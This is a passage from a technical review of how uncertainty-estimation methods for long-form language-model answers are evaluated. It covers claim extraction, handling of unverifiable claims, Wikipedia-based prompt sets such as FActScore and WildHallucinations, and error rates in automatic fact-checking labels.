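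For a man named Jason Martin, "rugby player" is therefore a better description than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will confirm it. Gunjal and Durrett produce such claims with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. In response to the first, the model states whether several people or things share the name in the claim and, if so, what kind of detail would tell them apart. In response to the second, it adds that detail to the claim. The procedure assumes that only one name in the claim is ambiguous, and it can't help if the model has no information about the other Ann Jansson.

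One experiment measured how much harm unnecessary detail can do, using ChatGPT answers from a dataset of 812 claims. For example, a rewriting prompt turned the atomic fact that an album came out in 2018 into the claim that the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album came out in 2018, which adds that the album is a compilation. A language model then wrote an article that supported the other facts in the answer but left out this added detail. If a checker accepted the original fact but rejected the rewrite, the added detail had changed the label.

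This happened for 4% of claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 13% with a simpler one. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and judged the added detail excessive in 44% of them for SAFE and 73% for the simpler prompt. These excessive cases make up about 2% and 10% of all claims, or 6% on average. If errors were independent, a 6% rate would produce at least one wrong label in about 60% of answers with 15 claims. However, the articles in the experiment deliberately omitted the added facts, whereas a real page about an album would usually say that it is a compilation. The experiment therefore measures how often rewriting makes a wrong label possible, and wrong labels should be less common in practice.

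Bouchard and colleagues' splitting prompt tells the model not to use pronouns as subjects. When they checked the claims by hand, 13 of the 410 (3%) still made no sense without the surrounding text.

### Matching claims back to tokens

Token-probability methods and CCP also need to match each claim to the words the model wrote, because the wording often differs. The Madonna biography contains the sentence "She was born on August 16, 1958, in Bay City, Michigan", while the claim is "Madonna's birthplace is Bay City, Michigan". Fadeeva and colleagues therefore show ChatGPT the claim and the sentence, and ask it to list the words in the sentence that help derive the claim. They compute the confidence score from the probabilities of those words.

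For Vicuna 13b, this step failed for about 5% of claims, either because ChatGPT declined to answer or because it listed words that were not in the original text. Fadeeva and colleagues excluded those claims, a little under 200, which left 3,617 in the Vicuna test set. About 22% of the remaining claims were unsupported. Including the excluded claims would have put that share between 21%, if all of them were supported, and 26%, if none were.

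The lost claims are probably not a random sample. A claim is harder to match if the splitting model reworded it heavily or drew on several sentences, and such claims may also be harder to check. Comparisons between token-based methods are still fair because they all lose the same claims. But methods that compare sampled answers need no matching, so a study of those methods can include claims that a study of CCP must omit.

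Rewriting claims so that they stand alone can make them harder to match to the original text. The splitting model may add a phrase like "the Swedish footballer" from an earlier sentence or from its own knowledge, and the original sentence then has no tokens that correspond to that phrase. A rule-based segmenter, such as the one in the MUCH benchmark, avoids this problem by cutting the original text directly.

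When a method multiplies token probabilities, the scores of nested claims are also linked, because an extra word can't raise the product. If the words matched to "Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969" include all those matched to "Command Module Pilot", the longer claim can't score higher. This is reasonable, since the longer claim has more ways to be wrong, but it means the splitting prompt partly determines the ranking.

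### Four reasons for a lack of support

A checker may find no support for a claim for very different reasons. The Marie Stopes example below comes from Fadeeva and colleagues, and the others come from Song and colleagues.

| Case | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958. | Wikipedia says that she died on October 2. |
| Not found | Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. | No search result mentions stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. |
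| Subjective | Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. | People can reasonably disagree. |
| Too vague | *All My Sons* has key themes. | The claim does not say what the themes are. |

Vague claims can look specific. One claim in Song and colleagues' study was that a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a named journal in 2019. Annotators could not tell whether this was true because the claim did not identify the review.

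Of the four claims in the table, only the one about Stopes is known to be false, but two labels cannot distinguish it from the others. Fadeeva and colleagues' human annotators could only mark a claim as supported or not, and they marked "Sagan was a prolific writer" as not supported. The Wikipedia passage listed next to it describes Carl Sagan as an astronomer and science communicator. CCP had given this claim almost complete confidence, so the label counts against CCP, even though the claim is largely a matter of opinion.

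### Two ways to filter claims

VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, tries to exclude subjective and vague statements when it extracts claims. Each "verifiable claim" describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or identity a reader needs to recognise it. A language model extracts these claims one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after to replace pronouns. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query and compares the claim with up to ten results.

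The filter keeps many claims from factual text and few from fiction, as it should. GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books yielded 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence and its biographies 2.1, but its short stories yielded only 0.03. Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. However, the comparison favored VeriScore, because the raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is exactly what VeriScore aims for, and SAFE's relevance check was left out.

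Later work has kept the approach. *VeriFastScore* (2025) uses the same definition but adds that the claim should be verifiable against reliable sources such as Wikipedia. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of accuracy, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

The filter selects statements that evidence could settle in principle, but a checker often can't tell from the evidence it finds whether they are true. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 extracted claims with the search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%) and contradicted only 9 (3%). The other 135 (42%) were inconclusive, nearly always because the results neither confirmed nor refuted some part of the claim. In seven cases, the results conflicted with each other.

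Song and colleagues then merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into one class, "unsupported", because so few were contradicted. The base rate of unsupported claims among these 320 is 45%, but dropping the inconclusive claims would leave a base rate of 5%. A random scorer's AUPRC for finding incorrect claims would then fall from 0.45 to 0.05, and the AUROC would depend on how a method happened to score the nine contradicted claims.

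Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, filter claims at the labelling stage instead. GPT-4 Turbo reads the relevant Wikipedia article and labels each claim "True", "False" or "Subjective", and they grade uncertainty methods only on the first two. Despite its name, the "Subjective" label is meant for claims that the article cannot verify as well as for opinions, so a factual claim that is missing from Wikipedia should drop out of the test set. Some probably stay in as "False". Jiang and colleagues mention a risk of "false negative annotations", true claims labelled "False", when an article is short.

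Bouchard and colleagues say they follow this filter, but their model decides whether a claim is objective without seeing the article. The claim about Zamfir Arbore and *Românul* is objective, so it would pass the filter, and their grading prompt would then label it incorrect because the article does not mention the newspaper. Jiang and colleagues' written rules would remove the claim. The two studies disagree about how much graph centrality improves on simpler methods. One possible reason, besides their different models and prompts, is that they treat missing facts differently, but neither study tested this.

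The objectivity filter can remove many claims. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, Llama 4's biographies averaged 21.65 claims each, or about 10,800 across 500 biographies, and 7,972 remained as objective. If the filter accounts for the whole difference, it removed about a quarter of the claims. The same calculation for answers on science and geography gives only 3%. Biographies may simply contain more praise, but with a difference this large, a method's results on the two test sets reflect the filter as well as the subject.

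Jiang and colleagues also draw their claims from five sampled answers per prompt instead of one, and merge the duplicates. This probably makes their test easier for methods that count agreement between answers, because an invented detail will often appear in only one of the five.

### Counting, dropping or keeping unverifiable claims

When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, researchers can count it as incorrect, drop it, or keep it in a third class. This choice can change which method ranks claims better, as an invented example shows. In a test set of 100 claims, the evidence supports 60 and contradicts 15. The other 25 are objective and specific, but the checker finds nothing about them. Method X ranks a supported claim above a contradicted one with probability 0.80, and above a not-found one with probability 0.70. For method Y, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.78.

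If not-found claims count as incorrect, there are 40 incorrect claims, and the AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = (15 × P(supported above contradicted) + 25 × P(supported above not found)) ÷ 40.

This gives (12 + 17.5) ÷ 40 = 0.74 for X and (11.1 + 19.5) ÷ 40 = 0.77 for Y, so Y is better. If the researchers drop the not-found claims, only the comparison with contradicted claims is left, and X is better.

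| Policy | Base rate | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count not-found claims as incorrect | 40% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Drop not-found claims | 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Keep a third class: supported against contradicted | 15% of all claims contradicted | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Keep a third class: supported against not found | 25% of all claims not found | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Every label in this example reports the evidence correctly, and neither method's scores change. The ranking depends on the mix of claims. With 15 contradicted claims, and not-found claims counted as incorrect, X leads if there are 11 or fewer not-found claims and Y leads if there are 12 or more. Song and colleagues' study had 15 inconclusive claims for every contradicted one. With that mix, X would get an AUROC of 0.71 and Y 0.78, and the AUROC would barely reflect how well either method detects contradicted claims.

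Y's higher figure for not-found claims is hard to interpret. If most of those claims are false, Y is better at detecting made-up claims. But if most are true and too minor for the source to mention, Y may only be giving low scores to obscure facts, and X is right to score them higher. At the extreme, if all 25 are true and as easy to judge as the supported claims, a good method should rank the two groups equally, with a probability of 0.5. In Min and colleagues' spot check, only 3 of 30 rejected claims had support elsewhere on the web. This favours counting not-found claims as incorrect, but the proportion could be very different for other models, topics or sources.

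Counting not-found claims as incorrect makes the most sense when users need a particular source to support every statement. For example, an editor who publishes only what a company's records confirm has to remove an unconfirmed statement even if it is true. The policy is also reasonable for major facts about well-documented subjects. If a long article about Madonna does not mention an Emmy, she probably has not won one.

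Dropping unverifiable claims gives cleaner labels for testing whether a method can detect false statements. However, the test then covers only claims that the source discusses, so it doesn't evaluate the confidence scores that users will see for all the other claims. Dropping claims can also leave very few false claims to test the method on.

Whether not-found claims are dropped or counted as incorrect also affects calibration. Suppose a method's average confidence is 0.8, both on all 100 claims and on the 75 that remain after the not-found claims are dropped. Of those 75, 60 are correct (80%), so the method looks well calibrated on average. If the 25 not-found claims count as incorrect, only 60% of the 100 claims are correct, and the same method looks overconfident by 20 percentage points.

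A third class preserves the most information and is the best choice for comparing methods. Researchers can report separate AUROCs for contradicted and not-found claims, as in the last two rows of the table, along with the number of claims in each class. If one method has the higher AUROC on both, it is better whatever the policy on unverifiable claims. If the results differ, readers can choose the figure that suits their use. The drawback is that three labels are harder to assign automatically. When Song and colleagues prompted models to label contradicted and inconclusive claims separately, the models agreed with human annotators less than when they used two labels. Human review of the unverifiable claims, as in Fadeeva et al. (2025), can reduce this problem. MUCH instead drops its neutral label.

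Subjective and vague claims need different treatment from claims for which the checker found no evidence. No source could show whether Longwood House is among the best museums of its kind, so a test of factual accuracy loses nothing by dropping that claim. A vague claim may have been clear in the original answer until the splitting step removed a name or date that the checker needed. Restoring that detail is better than dropping the claim, because a reader of the full answer could have checked it.

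## The prompts, and their reliance on topics that Wikipedia covers

Most test sets for claim-level uncertainty use prompts for a biography or a short description of a single person, place or thing, and nearly all of those subjects have a Wikipedia article. This makes the claims easy to check, but it also means that confidence scores are mostly tested on subjects that language models know fairly well.

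### Prompt sets built from Wikipedia

The most common prompts come from FActScore, the name of both a list of people and a fact-checker. Min and colleagues took the people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and kept only those with a Wikipedia page. They measured each person's popularity by the number of times the person appears in Wikipedia or the number of views their page gets, whichever is larger. They then divided the people into five bands, from "very rare" (below 100) to "very frequent" (100,000 or more), with each boundary ten times the one before. Combining these bands with four world regions gave 20 groups, which they sampled evenly. They had human annotators check biographies of 183 people and used another 500 people for automatic checking.

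ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most popular people to 16% for the rarest. Differences in popularity can therefore also affect how well a confidence score appears to work. Suppose five popularity bands supply the same number of claims each, with accuracies of 80%, 64%, 48%, 32% and 16%. (Only the first and last figures are ChatGPT's.) A method that scores every claim only by the person's popularity band would have a pooled AUROC of 0.76, although it can't tell a correct claim from an incorrect one in any biography. If all the people were in the same popularity band, its AUROC would be 0.5.

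Fadeeva and colleagues used a much narrower set of prompts. They asked GPT-4 to list the most famous people since 1900 and requested biographies of 100 of them. Estimating how famous someone is helps a method little on this set, but the set contains no obscure people. Since GPT-4 wrote the list, it can only include people that at least one model can name.

Papers don't share a definition of "rare". *SpanUQ* (2026) uses 2,000 people, of whom 30% have more than 100,000 page views a month, 40% have between 10,000 and 100,000, and 30% have fewer. A count of 9,000 would put someone in its rarest group but in the middle band of Min and colleagues' scale, although the two scales don't measure quite the same thing.

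Other prompt sets go beyond biography. PopQA contains short questions about subjects of varying popularity, including people, cities, movies and companies, according to *LoVeC* (2025). Jiang and colleagues adapted it for long answers by asking for a paragraph of facts about each subject. *SeSE* (2025) keeps only PopQA's less popular subjects, which should make the test harder, but it still checks the claims against each subject's Wikipedia page. Two models label every claim, and human annotators decide when the models disagree. The labeling instructions define a claim as true if the page verifies it, and as false if it contains errors or contradicts the page. A true fact that the page leaves out fits neither definition, and such omissions are likely to be more common when the article is short.

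LongFact has 2,280 prompts, 60 on each of 38 topics. According to *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people chose the topics and a language model wrote the prompts. LongFact's intended checker is SAFE, so a prompt doesn't need to match a Wikipedia article. Some studies use only part of the set, such as *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), which uses 1,140 questions.

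Bouchard and colleagues' FactScore-STEM-Geo set has 400 questions, 100 each on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body and mountains. In each category they took the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, and they grade the answers against those articles. This excludes only 18 of the 118 known elements, but it leaves out almost all mountains except the best documented.

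Long articles did not lead to a higher share of claims labelled correct. GPT-4o's share was 74% on FactScore-STEM-Geo and 79% on biographies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 71% and 72%. Technical facts may be harder to get right, or a long article on a mountain may still omit many true details that a model mentions, but the labels can't show which explanation is correct.

Newer work still often uses Wikipedia as a source of evidence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers four kinds of task. For the long-form task, it checks each claim against Wikipedia passages but then grades the response as a whole.

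### Prompt sets drawn from real conversations

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took the topics for *WildHallucinations* from WildChat, a collection of one million real conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-3.5 extracted proper nouns from the users' English messages, and GPT-4o checked them and removed names with more than one meaning. Zhao and colleagues then searched Google for each name, downloaded the top ten pages and discarded unusable ones, such as those that required a login. They dropped any name that had no usable pages left.

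The final set has 7,917 subjects, with an average of six web pages each. They range from Nigeria and the Vietnam War to the Dentaverse podcast and Jeyam Driving School. The fact-checking follows FActScore, except that it uses passages from the saved web pages. However, every model gets the same request to say in a paragraph what it knows about the subject, rather than a real user question.

FactBench does use real questions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took 294,333 distinct English prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, and reduced them to 1,000:

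1. A clustering program grouped the prompts by topic. It could not place 48.5% of them in any group, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues removed these as too specific.
2. A language model kept the prompts whose answers a web search could verify, which left about 70,000.
3. Two models rated these for clarity, general interest and whether a language model could be expected to answer them. The last criterion excludes questions that need live data. About 4,200 prompts had high enough ratings.
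4. An automatic fact-checker using Google labelled the claims in existing answers to these prompts as supported, unsupported or undecidable. The prompts with the worst answers went into the benchmark, after a manual check for unsuitable ones.

The final set covers 150 topics. The largest are travel itineraries (8.9%), medical questions (6.5%) and recipes (4.9%), which are very different from requests for a biography.

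The fourth step measures how bad an answer is by

H = (number unsupported + 0.5 × number undecidable) ÷ √(number of verifiable claims).

An answer with 25 verifiable claims has H = 1 if five are unsupported and none are undecidable. It also has H = 1 if ten are undecidable and none are unsupported, even if all ten are true. Choosing the prompts with the highest scores therefore selects both prompts that models answer badly and prompts that the fact-checker handles badly. This is a reasonable way to find difficult prompts for comparing language models. But when the prompts are used to grade confidence scores, they probably produce more unverifiable claims and more wrong labels than a random sample of the same conversations.

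Every set excludes some subjects, including those based on real conversations:

| Prompt set | Size | Usual evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 183 people checked by hand, 500 others | Wikipedia | People without a Wikipedia page |
| Most famous people since 1900 | 100 people | Wikipedia | Everyone who is not very famous |
| Long-form PopQA | Varies by study | Wikipedia | Subjects without a Wikipedia page |
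| LongFact | 2,280 prompts | Google | Anything outside 38 chosen topics |
| FactScore-STEM-Geo | 400 subjects | Wikipedia | Subjects with shorter articles |
| WildHallucinations | 7,917 subjects | Saved web pages | Ambiguous names, subjects with no usable page |
| FactBench | 1,000 prompts | Google | Unusual requests, live data, prompts that earlier models answered well |

### Accuracy with and without a Wikipedia page

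Zhao and colleagues found that 52% of the subjects in WildHallucinations had no Wikipedia page among their sources. This may slightly overstate the share with no article, because an article outside Google's top ten results would not count. But a test set limited to Wikipedia would miss around half of the names that users brought up. They also found that Wikipedia covers science and history best, and newer or more specialised subjects less well.

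In a comparison of eight models, all were less accurate on subjects without a Wikipedia page than on subjects with one, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. Command R and Command R+, two models that search the web before answering, were also less accurate on subjects without a page.

This comparison counts an answer as a success only if the evidence supports every claim in it, and it counts a refusal as a failure. On the 5,891 subjects that none of the five leading models refused to describe, the evidence supported an average of 95% of the claims in each GPT-4o answer, but it fully supported only 40% of the answers. Because GPT-4o's answers had about 27 claims each, small changes in claim accuracy have large effects on this measure. If errors were independent, a fall from 97% to 95% of claims supported would reduce the share of fully supported answers from 44% to 25%. The drop that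 Zhao and colleagues found may therefore correspond to a much smaller change in the base rate of incorrect claims.

Some of the drop may also come from differences in the available evidence. A subject with a Wikipedia page usually has at least one long, organised text in its sources, while a driving school may have only a home page and a directory entry. With so little text to check against, the checker is more likely to reject a true claim because no saved page mentions it. Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of rejected claims by hand and reported the errors by model, but not by whether the subject had a Wikipedia page. Models probably know less about subjects outside Wikipedia, but the comparison doesn't show how much less.

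Biography tests do contain plenty of errors to detect, especially if they include rare people. Among the five largest subject areas in Zhao and colleagues' results (people, culture, geography, computing and finance), people had the lowest average share of supported claims for 13 of the 15 models. Mistral-7B averaged 59% on people, compared with 86% on computing. The weakness of a biography test is that all the people in it are in Wikipedia, and that details such as birthplaces and career dates may be unlike the details in other kinds of answers.

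### How the selection works

Claims are easiest to label on the same subjects where language models are most accurate. A researcher who needs labels for thousands of claims can check them most easily when a single Wikipedia article covers most of what a model is likely to write. Models are also trained on Wikipedia, and subjects with long articles tend to appear often in other training text.

Popularity bands can reduce this problem, but only within Wikipedia. A person in Min and colleagues' "very rare" band is still notable enough to have an article. Local officials, small businesses and new software libraries often have no article, so no band covers them.

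Fan and colleagues chose LongFact to cover subjects other than biography. To make their labels reproducible, they kept 50 subjects with Wikipedia articles, which correspond to only 2% of LongFact's prompts. This is a sensible choice for a small study, and GPT-4o alone produced over 4,000 claims about these subjects. However, a good result on these prompts doesn't show that a method works on the questions for which researchers would need a web search.

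### Effects on the labels

If claims missing from a person's Wikipedia article count as incorrect, true claims can be mislabeled because the article is short. Suppose a model writes 20 true claims about each of two people. One has a long article that mentions 19 of them, and the other has a short article that mentions eight. The base rate of claims labeled incorrect is then 5% for the first person and 60% for the second.

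How often Wikipedia lacks support for a true claim depends on which claims are checked. Min and colleagues spot-checked rejected claims, found few true ones, and concluded that Wikipedia mentions most of the important information available elsewhere. Amatya and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles supported fewer than half of the claims that web results had supported. These results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the rejected claims were ones ChatGPT had made up, while claims with some support on the web can easily include true but minor details that an encyclopedia omits.

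FactScore-STEM-Geo tries to reduce the number of missing facts by selecting subjects with long Wikipedia articles. This approach makes the labels cleaner, but it excludes the obscure subjects that would make the test more representative. Researchers who rely only on Wikipedia have to make this trade-off.

### Rare subjects, recent events and other languages

Uncertainty methods that measure agreement between sampled answers may have trouble with rare subjects. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a whole biography to match. When they sampled more biographies, these were very similar to the first, so such methods would give the false claims high confidence. But when they asked only about the person's profession, the model gave inconsistent answers. If this happens more often with subjects the model only partly knows, a test set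 of well-known subjects will make agreement look more reliable than it is.

Recent events are almost absent from these prompt sets. A new company or election may not have a Wikipedia article yet. Even FactBench, which was designed for regular updates, removes requests for live data. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that their method is of limited use for claims about events after a model's training data ends, because it reflects only what the model has learned. The prompts therefore rarely test methods on recent events, where at least one method is expected to work poorly.

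Few studies test uncertainty methods in languages other than English. Fadeeva and colleagues also wrote their biography prompts in Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They could automate the checking only in English, so annotators compared 1,603 Chinese, 183 Arabic and 146 Russian claims with Wikipedia by hand. CCP had the highest AUROC for every model, but the second-best method varied. For the Chinese model Yi, CCP scored 0.64, asking the model whether its claim was true scored 0.63, and multiplying token probabilities scored 0.52, which is close to guessing. For the Russian model Vikhr, multiplying token probabilities came second at 0.63, and asking the model scored 0.58. Each language was tested with different models, so the variation could be due to the language or the model.

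The people in these prompts are also famous enough to have Wikipedia articles in many languages. A regional politician, by contrast, may have a detailed article in Russian and none in English. A checker that uses only English Wikipedia will find no support for anything a model writes about that politician, even if it is accurate.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) covers many more languages, 30 in all, but it measures how often models make errors, not how well confidence scores detect them. A language model wrote the prompts, and Wikipedia articles served as references. After adjusting for answer length, the paper finds no apparent correlation between the error rate and the amount of digital text in a language. This is surprising if one expects models to do worse in languages with less training text. One possible explanation is that a small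 Wikipedia mostly covers internationally known subjects, so the questions are about subjects a model can learn about from English text. Questions about local subjects without an article could give a different result.

### The case for a fixed source

The main argument for using Wikipedia is that a dated copy makes labels repeatable. If claims were checked with live Google searches, one team could get a better AUROC than another just because Google returned more useful pages that week.

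Web evidence can cover more topics than Wikipedia without being more reliable. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 rejected claims from Command R and Command R+ and attributed 18% of the rejections to contradictory information on the web. For example, one source called Dongmei Zhang of Microsoft Research Asia assistant managing director, and another called her deputy managing director.

The argument for using topics that Wikipedia covers is strongest when researchers are testing whether a small change to a method improves it. They need labels that stay the same between the two tests, and a narrow range of topics is less of a problem. The argument is much weaker when researchers recommend a method for general use, because repeatable labels on famous people don't show how the method performs on claims about a user's employer or a newly released program.

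Researchers can also get fixed evidence without Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues saved the web pages for each subject before they tested any model, so other researchers can check claims against the same text. This takes more work than downloading Wikipedia. The saved pages average about 70,000 tokens per subject. Some are irrelevant, and many repeat each other. But saving them gives a broad test set the fixed evidence that Fan and colleagues wanted from Wikipedia.

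### Whether the choice of prompts changes which method is best

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* provides the best evidence that it does. The study tested seven models on FActScore biographies, LongFact and WildHallucinations, and for all three, GPT-4o checked the claims using Wikipedia and Google. The table compares two of the study's methods. "Agreement" is the share of extra sampled answers that support the claim, and "self-rating" is the model's own confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures are AUROCs, with agreement first.

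| Model | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.831 / 0.711 | 0.773 / 0.669 | 0.820 / 0.798 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.825 / 0.732 | 0.737 / 0.742 | 0.783 / 0.812 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.819 / 0.650 | 0.801 / 0.679 | 0.813 / 0.681 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.798 / 0.708 | 0.763 / 0.726 | 0.778 / 0.729 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.838 / 0.642 | 0.819 / 0.626 | 0.825 / 0.704 |
| Qwen2 57B | 0.823 / 0.693 | 0.783 / 0.713 | 0.817 / 0.772 |
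| Qwen2 72B | 0.834 / 0.716 | 0.766 / 0.771 | 0.777 / 0.792 |

On biographies, agreement among sampled answers works better than self-rating for all seven models, by at least 0.09. On WildHallucinations, self-rating works slightly better for the two largest models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, and trails by less than on biographies for the other five. A researcher who tested only biographies would therefore overestimate the benefit of sampling extra answers, which also takes much more computation than self-rating.

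The calibration results change even more. Agreement has a lower ECE than self-rating for all seven models on biographies, but self-rating has the lower ECE for six of the seven on WildHallucinations. This is probably partly a base-rate effect. Models tend to rate their own claims highly, which harms calibration less when more of the claims are correct.

Wikipedia coverage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Self-rating also has the advantage on LongFact for the two largest models, though only by 0.005, and Fan and colleagues describe LongFact's subjects as popular topics. Their results show a similar change when every subject has a Wikipedia article. Closeness centrality, one of the graph methods, had a higher average AUROC than claim-response entailment on biographies (0.841 compared with 0.833), but a lower one on their 50 LongFact subjects (0.714 compared with 0.723). These differences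 are small, but they suggest that the type of subject can matter even when Wikipedia covers every subject.

WildHallucinations could help separate the two explanations. About 4,100 of its subjects have no Wikipedia page among their sources and about 3,800 do, but *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports a single AUROC for both groups. Comparing separate AUROCs for subjects in the same area and of similar popularity would show whether a method that works on subjects with a Wikipedia source also works on those without one.

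## How often the labels are wrong

A fact-checker can get a model's average accuracy right and still mislabel many of the claims. Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 60 true and 40 false, and the checker rejects 10 of the true ones and accepts 10 of the false ones. The checker's estimate of the model's accuracy is still 60%, but 20% of its labels are wrong. The average is enough for comparing language models, but grading confidence scores requires the individual labels.

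### FActScore's 2% error

Min and colleagues report an error rate of less than 2% for automatic FActScore, measured as the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole language model, such as 58.7% and 58.3% for ChatGPT. This figure applies only if the user picks the better version of the checker for each model. The version that uses LLaMA with a stricter test was within 2 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 10 points too low for Perplexity AI. The version that uses ChatGPT as the judge was within 1 point for Perplexity AI but 5 to 7 points too high for the other two.

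For single claims, Min and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for finding unsupported claims. The share of wrong labels follows from it. If people reject a share *g* of the claims, the checker rejects a share *p*, and both reject a share *h*, then F1 = 2h ÷ (g + p), and the share of wrong labels is g + p − 2h. Therefore

share of wrong labels = (g + p) × (1 − F1).

| Biographies by | Judge | Error in the average | F1 | Wrong labels (estimate) |
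|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | LLaMA, stricter test | 1.4 points | 0.83 | 20% |
| InstructGPT | ChatGPT | 5.1 points | 0.88 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | LLaMA, stricter test | 0.4 points | 0.71 | 24% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 6.8 points | 0.80 | 15% |

The last column is approximate, because FActScore gives each answer the same weight while F1 pools all the claims. But the judge with the more accurate average clearly produces less accurate labels. In 100 claims from ChatGPT's biographies, the LLaMA version accepts about 12 unsupported claims and rejects about 12 supported ones, so the errors cancel in the average. ChatGPT as judge accepts about 11 unsupported claims and rejects only 4 supported ones. Its labels are better for grading confidence scores, though it still labels about one unsupported claim in four as correct. On Perplexity AI's biographies, F1 was only 0.53 with LLaMA and 0.66 with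 ChatGPT.

The open version of FActScore has been compared with human judgments only on average scores. Lage and Ostermann found that Gemma, the judge they chose, was off by 1.7 to 6.3 points. Another candidate, Qwen, was off by 0.3 points for InstructGPT and 18.9 for Perplexity AI, so a small error on one model's text is weak evidence that the labels are good.

The human labels are sometimes wrong too. Min and colleagues had two people label the same tenth of the data, and the two agreed on 96% of the claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity AI. Some of the apparent checker errors are therefore probably human mistakes or claims on which people reasonably disagree.

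### SAFE and its human raters

According to VentureBeat, SAFE's verdicts matched human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If every shared verdict is correct, SAFE's accuracy is 72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%, or about 93%. This estimate is optimistic because SAFE and a human rater can both be wrong about the same fact, and nobody re-examined the facts on which they agreed.

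The developers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker rather than a real fact-checker. VentureBeat agreed that a fair test would need expert fact-checkers and more information about the raters.

The labels came from the biography data of Min and colleagues, whose paper describes the raters. They were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, took a two-hour qualification test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. This partly answers the objection, but the raters could use only English Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web, so some of the 76 cases decided in SAFE's favor may involve true facts that Wikipedia omits.

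Expert labels can also be unreliable. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, specialists labelled claims as true or false. Their Krippendorff's alpha on the test set was 0.39, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge matched the final expert labels with an F1 of 0.69, averaged over the two classes. Professional fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had rejected and the experts had accepted. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. *DeepFact* also found domain experts unreliable at labelling claims from long AI-written research reports.

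### Human and automatic labels for the same methods

Fadeeva and colleagues graded five uncertainty methods with both human and FActScore labels. They took 100 claims from biographies by Vicuna 13b and had two annotators check each one against the person's Wikipedia article. A claim counted as supported only if both annotators marked it so, and 70.1% of the claims met this standard. FActScore's verdicts matched the human labels for 77.2%. (Neither percentage is possible with exactly 100 claims, so the number they scored was probably slightly different.)

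The table gives the AUROC of each method. The last column comes from the full Vicuna test set, which has only automatic labels.

| Method | 100 claims, human labels | 100 claims, FActScore labels | 3,617 claims, FActScore labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Asking the model if the claim is true | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Multiplying token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
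| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| FActScore's own verdicts | 0.72 | – | – |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probabilities at the least certain word of the claim. Perplexity uses the average log probability of the words, so a longer claim does not automatically get a lower score.

An accuracy of 77.2% is not much better than the 70.1% a checker would get by accepting every claim. FActScore gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so its AUROC is the average of two rates: the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. An AUROC of 0.72 and an accuracy of 77.2% imply rates of about 85% and 59%. In 100 claims, it therefore rejected about 11 that were supported and accepted about 12 that were not. These errors almost cancel, as in the example at the start of this section, so FActScore's estimate of Vicuna's accuracy would be off by only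 about 2 points. But more than a third of the claims it labelled incorrect were correct according to the annotators.

CCP agreed with human judgments better than the FActScore labels meant for evaluating it did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty methods can be a strong alternative to fact-checkers that use an outside source. The comparison somewhat favours CCP, though, because AUROC uses the full range of CCP's scores, while FActScore's verdicts have only two values, which leaves many pairs of claims tied.

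The sample is also very small, with about 70 supported and 30 unsupported claims. A standard approximation gives CCP's AUROC a standard error of about 0.05 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The difference of 0.06 between CCP and FActScore has a standard error between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on how much their errors overlap, so it could easily be due to chance. CCP's lead of 0.09 over token entropy is suggestive at best. The order of the other four methods, all between 0.65 and 0.69, is almost meaningless. These calculations treat the claims as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if several came from the same biography.

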